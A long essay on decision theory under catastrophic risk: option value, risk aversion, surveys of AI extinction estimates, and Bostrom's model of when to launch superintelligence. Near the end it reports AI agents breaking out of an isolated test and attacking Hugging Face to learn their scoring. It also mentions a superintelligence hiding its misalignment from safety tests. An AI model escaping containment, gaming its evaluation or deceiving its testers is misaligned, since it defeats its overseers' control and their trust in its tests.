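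Suppose success with a technology is worth 100, the status quo is worth 40 and extinction is worth 0. There is a 10 per cent chance that using the technology would kill everyone, and a study could show for certain whether it would.

| Choice | If the technology is safe (90%) | If it is fatal (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use it | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Use it now | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Study it, then decide | 100 | 40 | 94 |

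Someone who only compared using the technology now with never using it would use it now. Waiting for the study is better than either, because it turns a 10 per cent chance of extinction into a 10 per cent chance of keeping the status quo. Its advantage over using the technology now is the risk multiplied by the value of the status quo (0.1 × 40 = 4), so the advantage grows as the status quo becomes more valuable. If the status quo were worth 90, using the technology now and never using it would both be worth 90, and waiting would be worth 99.

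A permanent loss can matter more than a gain of the same size and probability, even without an extra penalty for permanence, because people can still choose the gain later but can't undo the loss. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) stresses that this consideration corrects a common mistake, which is to replace uncertain results with their averages as if nobody would learn anything before the next decision. A calculation done properly already includes it, so it shouldn't be added again. The paper also answers another economist, A. M. Freeman, who had argued that option value could be negative. He had confused it with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be negative when the immediate benefits of going ahead are large enough.

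The value of waiting also depends on whether people can learn what they need to know without going ahead. Finding out whether there is enough oil under the sea off California to be worth extracting probably requires drilling. But biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for at least some development is stronger if people can learn only by developing. They think this is less often true of uncertainty about environmental damage than of uncertainty about profits.

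The collider has a similar imbalance. Physicists can study the danger through theory and cosmic rays while the machine is off, but they may have to run it to find out whether it leads to an unforeseen discovery. Waiting could therefore settle the argument about strangelets without reducing the uncertainty about the speculative benefits.

A small trial is sometimes a good compromise. In the example, suppose that if the technology is fatal, a trial has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and otherwise reveals the danger. The trial is then worth

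0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 40 = 93.6

which is almost as good as the harmless study. If the trial were as dangerous as full use, it would be worth only 90.

### What waiting can cost

So far the study has been free, harmless and always right. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time gives the points at which waiting is no better than using the technology now:

| Problem with waiting | Break-even point |
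|---|---|
| Humanity loses everything during the wait | 4.3% chance |
| Success comes later and is worth less | 4.4% less |
| The opportunity disappears, leaving the status quo | 7.4% chance |
| The study sometimes gives the wrong answer | 93.1% accuracy |

The study is worth waiting for only if it is surprisingly accurate. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the technology is safe or fatal. Because safe technologies are nine times as common as fatal ones, false alarms are as common as true ones, and a warning means only a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Using the technology despite a warning is then worth 50, which is more than the status quo, so the study would not change the decision and there would be no point in waiting for it. With 95 per cent accuracy, waiting would be worth slightly more than using the technology immediately, at 91.1 compared with 90.

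A vaccine is much less useful after the epidemic, so researchers who wait for complete information about its safety may miss the period when it could have saved most people. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues more generally that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually and sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether. It also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which applies to caution as well as risk-taking.

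A ban meant to last until a study is finished may stay in force afterwards. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* observes that regulations are hard to reverse and that governments rarely remove them. In the paper's example, if a regulator sees a 5 per cent chance that a temporary ban will become permanent, waiting has an expected value of 91.3 and is still the better choice. At 10 per cent, the expected value of waiting falls to 88.6, and allowing the technology immediately is better.

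The status quo may be dangerous too. Suppose success with the technology would remove all other existential risks, and humanity faces a 20 per cent risk per century without it. The cumulative risk during the wait then reaches 4.3 per cent in a little under 20 years, after which the study is no longer worth the delay. With a risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity could wait more than 400 years. Only dangers that the technology would remove count against waiting, so an asteroid that is just as likely to wipe out humanity either way is no reason to hurry.

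Several small drawbacks can together outweigh the advantage of waiting, even if none does alone. With a 2 per cent chance of losing everything during the wait and a 5 per cent chance that the ban never ends, the expected value is 0.98 × 91.3, or about 89.5. A defender of caution therefore has to say what people will learn by waiting and how long it will take. Otherwise, the option-value argument is as speculative as the unspecified discovery it was supposed to outweigh.

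### Diminishing value

Permanent losses can also matter more than gains when there is nothing to learn. If each additional life adds less value than the one before, losing all future lives does more harm than doubling their number does good. Suppose value grows with the square root of the number of lives, so that four times as many lives are twice as good. Doubling the number of future lives then adds about 41 per cent to their value, while extinction removes all of it. The chance of a doubling must therefore be about 2.4 times the chance of extinction to make up for the risk. Bounded utility has a similar effect once value is close enough to its limit.

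Like Kent's appeal to risk aversion, this argument doesn't favour caution if the benefit would be to save humanity from another disaster. The value of additional lives also can't decline too steeply. If value grew with the logarithm of the number of lives, having no lives would be infinitely bad, and no benefit could justify even the smallest increase in the risk of extinction.

Bostrom notes that material wealth adds less and less to a person's well-being, and that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But he doubts this would hold for resources that greatly extended people's lives and mental powers. A total utilitarian also counts the trillionth happy life as much as the first. Diminishing value is therefore a poor defence for people who argue for caution by adding up 10¹⁷ future lives.

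### Risk aversion

Someone can value every life equally and still dislike gambling with them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates this with a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from each new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, which she thinks are equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species to 49, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

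The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows for this choice. For a gamble with two outcomes, it starts with the worse outcome and adds

*R*(chance of the better outcome) × (difference between the outcomes)

where *R* is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If *R*(*x*) = *x*, the result is ordinary expected value. If *R*(*x*) = *x*¹·⁵, a 50 per cent chance counts as about 35 per cent, so Sheila values the second reserve at 35 birds.

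With this attitude to risk, using the technology now is worth 85.4 and studying it first is worth 91.2, so the advantage of waiting grows from 4 to nearly 6. But a risk-averse person also minds the dangers of waiting, so a chance of about 4.3 per cent of losing everything in the meantime is still enough to remove the advantage.

### Futures worse than extinction

Kent used risk aversion to argue against running RHIC. Pettigrew reaches a very different result by including a future worse than extinction. In his model a value of 1 is one year of extraordinarily happy life, and a long future has ten billion people for a billion years:

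| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99 per cent |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

He compares a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 with one that raises it by the same amount, peacefully and painlessly. The chances of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so preventing extinction adds about a billion happy years in expectation.

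For someone whose *R* is *x*¹·⁵, the happy future has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and the miserable one about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The miserable future now counts nearly five times as much, so reducing the chance of both looks like an improvement. A moderately risk-averse person who accepts the rest of the model should therefore support the charity that makes extinction more likely. The answer changes at an exponent of about 1.4, which means Sheila would still want to prevent extinction if she valued her gamble at more than about 38 birds.

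Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply to people who are not risk-averse themselves. He imagines a climber leading a roped group of eight up a dangerous mountain. She can't consult the others, but she knows that three would rather turn back than risk a serious injury and five would go on. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that when our choices could harm others, we should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too.

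Pettigrew's result stays the same if the estimate of near-term extinction changes. It also stays the same if both long futures are made larger, since that adds misery as well as happiness. The result can change if the happy future contains something valuable, such as great art, with no equally bad counterpart in the miserable one. With an exponent of 1.5, this has to make the happy future about 2.5 times as valuable, but with an exponent of 1.6, even eight times is not enough. Pettigrew doesn't tell readers to redirect their donations. He expects many to conclude that one of the assumptions must be wrong, and is undecided himself.

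Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject the argument from the climbers. They suggest that the leader should turn back because the climbers have not consented to a serious risk of harm, which is a reason to avoid it whatever anyone's attitude to risk. Another difficulty is that our choices affect which people will exist in the future. Suppose a child born to you in your twenties would have either a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up disliking risk. A different child, born in your thirties, would have a satisfactory life and grow up liking risk. If you adopt the attitude of whichever child you have, you will always conclude that you should have had the other one. Mogensen (2024) argues in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long run future* that no known way of adding up people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk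 and gives acceptable results when our choices affect how many people exist.

These objections don't refute the argument for someone who is herself risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that causing extinction is a bad way to prevent a miserable future. She could work against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming instead. If two projects reduce the chance of a miserable future equally, the one that replaces it with a good future is better than one that replaces it with extinction, whatever her attitude to risk. They also doubt that humanity would die out voluntarily, because so many people want children. Any realistic attempt to cause extinction would probably be violent and might leave survivors in a worse world.

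This reply is persuasive about what to do, but it doesn't show that a risk-averse person must rank survival above extinction. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, Knutsson (2025) treats extinction, astronomical suffering and the absence of positive value as separate dangers, because reducing one may increase another. Risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst possible outcome, so it strengthens the case for preventing extinction only if extinction is that outcome.

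Risk aversion can even count against waiting for new options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets, ours and another. There is a 70 per cent chance that all civilisations become utopias, worth 100 each; otherwise they all become dystopias, worth −100 each. If *R*(*x*) = *x*², a single planet's future is worth −2, slightly worse than extinction at 0. Someone with this attitude to risk would want to end life here, and on the other planet too if she could. If humanity survives long enough, it can develop technology with a 50 per cent chance of ending life on the other planet.

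Ending life here at once is better by her valuation than waiting, although waiting seems the obvious choice. Ending it now leaves the other planet's future, which is worth −2, while waiting and then ending life wherever possible is worth −15.5. Waiting adds a possible outcome in which both planets are empty, which lies between the best and the worst. Given her attitude to risk, adding it reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst. She therefore has a reason not to wait for the means to end life on one of the planets, even though she began by wanting to avoid a terrible gamble on both.

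## Are the risks and benefits of advanced AI too uncertain to compare?

Some people fear that AI systems more capable than any human will escape control and wipe out humanity. Others hope that the same systems will end most disease or protect us from other disasters. Neither has ever happened, but many AI researchers don't consider the risk remote. They put the chance of such a catastrophe at around 10 per cent, whereas nobody at Brookhaven thought strangelets were that likely to destroy the Earth.

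### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The newest large survey of these opinions comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 replies. It collected the replies in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026.

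The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Someone who trusted every respondent equally would use the mean in an expected-value calculation. The mean is nearly twice the median because some researchers gave very high answers.

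These estimates include permanent disempowerment, which humanity might survive, as well as extinction. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can think a disaster has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

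Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In an earlier exercise, 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Even the sceptics' figure is 60,000 times the supernova bound on the risk from RHIC.

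Differences in knowledge of AI safety may explain part of the gap in risk estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the finding doesn't show that the better-informed estimates are right.

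Forecasts can agree and still be wrong. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 language models' answers to the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than human experts give. The models learned from much the same human writing, so their answers hardly count as 241 independent opinions.

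### What forecasters expect AI to do for people

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). In June and July, it asked about benefits (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). Forecasters considered a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

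| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts also expected rapid progress to raise economic growth in rich countries from about 2 per cent a year recently to 5 per cent by 2050, but they didn't expect people to feel much more satisfied with their lives.

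A rough comparison is possible. By 2100, rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe killed exactly 10 per cent of today's 8.3 billion people, the extra risk would mean about 66 million more expected deaths. Rapid progress would also prevent about 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases, so at that rate it would take about 58 years to save as many people. If a catastrophe killed everyone, it would take nearly 600 years, even without counting future generations.

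Medians from separate questions don't strictly combine like this. The forecasters were also comparing two possible worlds, not predicting what would happen if a government slowed AI down. Still, the calculation is specific enough that a critic can argue that it leaves out most of the benefits, or that the catastrophe would be much worse, and look for evidence on either point.

The cancellation argument depends on benefits far larger than these. Ending malaria would be wonderful, but it would not save humanity from extinction or multiply the number of future lives. Careful estimates of benefits on that scale are much scarcer than estimates of catastrophe, although Bostrom's 2026 model of when to build superintelligence includes assumed values for some very large benefits.

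*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is the closest thing to a survey of opinion on vast benefits. It reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023. About 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, while 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely good one.

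Many researchers assign more than a tiny probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI. But "extremely good" could mean a century of prosperity or a billion years of it, and without a value for the gain, nobody can work out how probable it must be to outweigh the risk.

Preventing a catastrophe that something else would have caused is one vast benefit with a definite size. The Institute's forecasts allow a crude check on that size. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent. Subtracting the 10 per cent for AI leaves about 5 per cent for everything else. With slow progress, AI's 2 per cent was roughly 30 per cent of the total, which again leaves about 5 per cent.

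If AI were going to protect people from pandemics and nuclear war, we would expect the second part to be smaller when progress is rapid, but these figures show no sign of that. They seem to be weak evidence, because medians don't subtract neatly, some forecasters thought AI would play a part in almost any catastrophe, and protection might come only after 2100. Still, they are some evidence about a benefit that its supporters usually just assert.

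### Is a 10 per cent risk Pascalian?

People sometimes dismiss worries about AI as a Pascal's mugging. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* answers that people who work in AI safety put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. None of them told its author that the chance was minuscule but still decisive because so many future lives were at stake. If forced to pick a number, the author would guess about 1 per cent, which is roughly how common red hair is and not hard to think about.

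People take precautions against much smaller risks than those in the expert forecasts. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and this causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Pilots still practise flying on one engine, and nobody calls this a case of Pascal's mugging. The comparison doesn't justify acting on a probability of 10⁻²⁰, but it suggests that even the lowest expert forecast, 0.08 per cent, is well within the range that people normally take seriously.

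The philosopher Huw Price uses airline safety to suggest a standard for AI. His *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which grew out of a preprint with Matthew Connolly, estimates that airlines have about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that threatens the whole species. He also recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers thought the chance was about one in 100. In 1986, managers overruled engineers who wanted to delay the launch of *Challenger*, and seven people died when it exploded.

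Price thinks the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it would do much more harm than wrongly heeding it. This is a persuasive argument for doing more research but a weaker one for giving up AI, since someone who believes that AI will save humanity from another disaster thinks giving it up would be just as harmful. But the mere possibility of such a rescue does not offset a 10 per cent risk that AI causes extinction. The rescue would have to be about as likely.

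### The complaint about made-up numbers

Many sceptics who call the argument Pascalian mean that nothing supports the probability it uses, not that the probability is tiny. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, these estimates are personal judgements expressed as numbers, because there are no similar past events to count and no well-tested theory of how AI might cause extinction.

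A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone's estimates of very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of several rare disasters a 1 per cent chance, another gives each a hundredth of that, 0.01 per cent, and none of the disasters happens. Under the scoring rule that adds the squared errors, the first forecaster scores 0.0002 on each question and the second practically zero, a difference too small to notice among their scores on ordinary questions.

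Some of the people who estimate the risk acknowledge how uncertain their estimates are. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that such claims can't be proved or disproved. If humanity survives to 2036, that will be only weak evidence that a forecast of 1 per cent was better than a forecast of 10 per cent.

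Reporting the risk from AI as a number conceals a further difficulty, which is that nobody can list all the harms, let alone give each one a probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the assessment of new drugs, where regulators usually know what could go wrong, such as liver damage, and need only find out how often it does.

Carpenter and colleagues' remedy is to have one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurers estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one government exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, given the exact street corner and wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues believe working through the details would temper both complacency and excessive pessimism. But the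 exercise they propose covers only harms. To compare risks with benefits, someone would have to describe how AI could prevent an extinction in as much detail as how it could cause one.

The complaint about made-up numbers seems right, but it doesn't support going ahead with AI. A claim that the risk is one in a million has no better support than a claim that it is one in ten, and the probability of a vast benefit is at least as much of a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments choose policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. This resembles the rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities. But taken strictly, their proposal would rule out insurance, which wastes money if the risk is negligible.

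The numbers don't settle policy anyway. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

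### The probability of making a difference

Even a well-supported 10 per cent probability of disaster would not fully answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, because the charge also depends on how much an act changes that probability. In an argument from April 2026, God will toss a fair coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land the right way in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, which is not Pascalian, but the chance that paying the stranger will change the result is minute.

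A reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* who works in AI safety made the same point and considered it the best defence of the sceptics. The risk may be large, but a typical person's influence on it may be vanishingly small.

Whether a career in AI safety is a Pascal's mugging depends on how small its influence is. Suppose it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 20,000. With 8.3 billion people alive, that saves 415,000 lives in expectation. One in 20,000 is also a better chance than voters or campaigners usually have of deciding a national election. If the influence is instead one in 10¹⁵, the career saves less than a hundred-thousandth of a life in expectation unless one also counts future generations, and relying on them at such long odds does look like a mugging. The April argument supports the more hopeful view on the grounds that almost anyone can reach a president or the head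 of an AI company through a short chain of acquaintances. Such a chain makes influence possible, but the argument doesn't establish how much of it is lost at each link.

The work might also do harm, for example if a safety technique makes it easier to build more powerful systems. Suppose a project has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the probability of extinction by 50 in a million and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The net reduction is then only one in a million, or 8,300 expected lives. The risk of harm is a real worry, because people in the field disagree about which projects make things worse.

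A company deciding whether to build a dangerous system controls only part of the risk and benefit from AI, because its rivals will carry on if it stops. Suppose the total risk is 10 per cent if the company builds the system and 9.9 per cent if it doesn't. Building it then adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, which is still an expected loss of 8.3 million lives. But the company also adds less benefit than it hoped, since its rivals would discover most of the same cures. A government that can stop every company, or an agreement among several governments, has a much larger effect on both the risk and the benefit.

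### What would break the symmetry?

AI fails the test of swapping the acts of building it and not building it, because a superhuman system can escape control only if somebody builds it, whereas many of the benefits, such as a malaria vaccine, might eventually come from ordinary research. This difference is a reason to think the risk is real, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. Supporters of building AI can also answer that some discoveries may be beyond human researchers.

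Events in 2026 give some support to both sides:

- In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored.
- In October, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical results from one of its models, which Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites among the sources of his profession's fears.
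- AI has also helped scientists design new viruses, as Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) notes.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can work together on something their developers never authorised, and that a company can fail to contain them. It provides little direct evidence about extinction, because the agents were trying to get a better score, and breaking into computers is far from killing 8.3 billion people. The mathematical results suggest that AI may make discoveries that people would otherwise make much later or not at all, but proving a theorem does not itself cure disease, much less secure humanity's future.

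Evidence that AI is becoming more capable tends to raise the chances of both great harm and great benefit. The virus research is the clearest case, since the same skill could help someone make a treatment or a weapon. But a system that ignores its developers is more dangerous and less likely to deliver the benefits they built it for, so incidents like the one in July point to more harm and less benefit, unless they frighten people into making AI safer. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that to happen, with smaller disasters leading to protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

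Doubts about what AI can do in the physical world also apply to both the risks and the benefits. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that a virus designed by AI would probably not work, because temperature, sequence and timing all have to be right. He said that if designing one were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. Anyone who doubts for this reason that AI could engineer a plague should also expect it to produce fewer cures.

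## What happens when the benefits of superintelligence are measured?

Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can at least estimate how many years of life the cures would add. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes this kind of estimate for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. He asks whether people now alive could expect to live longer if someone built it, given that it might kill them all. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing if it shared our goals. He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient.

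### The go/no-go rule

Let *L* be people's average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, and suppose that a successful launch multiplies it by *k*. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*)*kL* is greater than *L*, which means

*x* < 1 − 1/*k*

Bostrom sets *L* at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). For life after a successful launch, he uses the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. Someone who faced that rate for ever would live about 1,400 years on average. Going from 40 years to 1,400 makes *k* equal to 35, so launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97.1 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33.3 per cent. The rule gives the following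 limits for these and other lifespans:

| Life expectancy after success | *k* | Highest risk worth taking | If life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 1.5 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 80 years | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 400 years | 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 1,400 years | 35 | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| 40,000 years | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

As in the break-even formula, the loss is fixed while the gain grows with *k*, so a large enough *k* brings the limit arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

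The rule shows only that, on these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent. When readers discussed the paper online, Bostrom said that the rule isn't meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The rule leaves out how the benefits are shared, whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fiftieth, the option of launching later, and people not yet born.

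The rule assumes, too, that a launch that doesn't kill everyone will give everyone the longer life. Suppose instead that it does so with probability *a*, and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40 years. The condition becomes

(1 − *x*)(1,400*a* + 40(1 − *a*)) > 40

The highest risk worth taking is 77 per cent if *a* is 10 per cent, 25 per cent if *a* is 1 per cent, and only 3 per cent if *a* is 0.1 per cent. Nobody has measured *a*. A supporter can make up for a low value by imagining a longer life, perhaps through what Bostrom calls mind uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer with backup copies. If success brings even a 1 per cent chance of living 140,000 years, the limit goes back to 97 per cent.

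Discounting, which means giving less weight to later years, lowers the risk worth taking for a longer life. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years of life today, and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33. The highest risk worth taking to gain the longer life therefore falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Even an endless life would raise it only to 45 per cent, so discounting has much the same effect as a limit on utility.

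Making life after the launch twice as good raises the limit from 44 to 72 per cent. The limit drops to 61 per cent if additional years also have diminishing value, at a typical rate that Bostrom takes from health economics. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and twice as much life, but would accept one for slightly more than two and a half times as much, which many people would probably also refuse.

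### When to launch

People can also wait for a safer launch. Bostrom's timing model has four inputs:

- *m*₀, the yearly death rate before the launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5 per cent.
- *m*₁, the death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400.
- The risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today.
- The fraction by which safety research lowers that risk each year.

A year's wait lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die during it and miss the longer life. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance. If *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, this happens when the risk reaches

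(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, that takes 9.4 years. If the risk is already below 18.6 per cent, waiting shortens life expectancy.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these waits before discounting or any other adjustment:

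| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

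Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, but if it improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

Further assumptions lengthen or shorten the wait. With a 10 per cent yearly fall in risk, the results are:

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
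|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting matters much more when safety improves slowly. If safety improves by 1 per cent a year and the initial risk is 50 per cent, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

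The risk can still be large after the best wait. On the assumptions in the last row, the chance that the launch kills everyone is between 18 and 21 per cent.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study a finished but undeployed system. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months after the system is finished, then at 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. If the system is available today with a 20 per cent risk, the best pause is 1.3 years.

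In another scenario, researchers would normally need five more years to build the system, and safety would improve by 5 per cent a year in the meantime. If they could build it at once, they would do better to build it and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. I calculate from Bostrom's inputs that the risk at launch would be about 10.5 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent on the slower schedule, but the launch would come four and a half years sooner. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for hurrying depends on the expected burst of safety progress once the system is built, and on people actually pausing to take advantage of it.

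His last model includes safety tests for a system whose level of danger is unknown. A system with a 30 per cent risk, for example, has a 30 per cent chance of failing each test. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent.

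These figures assume that dangerous systems tend to fail safety tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay criticising Bostrom's paper, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, might hide its misalignment. If it could behave well whenever it recognised a test, a series of passes would be much weaker evidence of safety than it is in the model.

### Counting only people now alive

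All these models take a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who dies during a delay loses a possible 1,400 years of life, and a child born during the delay does not make up for that loss. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* also counted future people, and mainly for that reason it reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that very long delays are worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

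Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, looks at timing from humanity's point of view. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most mental tasks.) Superintelligence might wipe out humanity when someone deploys it, but if it works, it can protect us from dangers such as engineered diseases and nuclear war. The cost of waiting is the chance that one of those dangers destroys humanity first. If *d* is the yearly rate of such disasters and a successful launch removes them all, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to

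*d*/(*d* + *r*)

This is Bostrom's formula with extinction in place of individual death and no danger after success. As with the life-saving discovery at RHIC, the value of humanity's future drops out. Starting from a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the two approaches give very different answers:

| What makes waiting costly | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of present people die each year | 18.6% | 9 years |
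| Other existential risks of 20% per century | 2.1% | 30 years |
| Other existential risks of 1% per century | 0.1% | 59 years |

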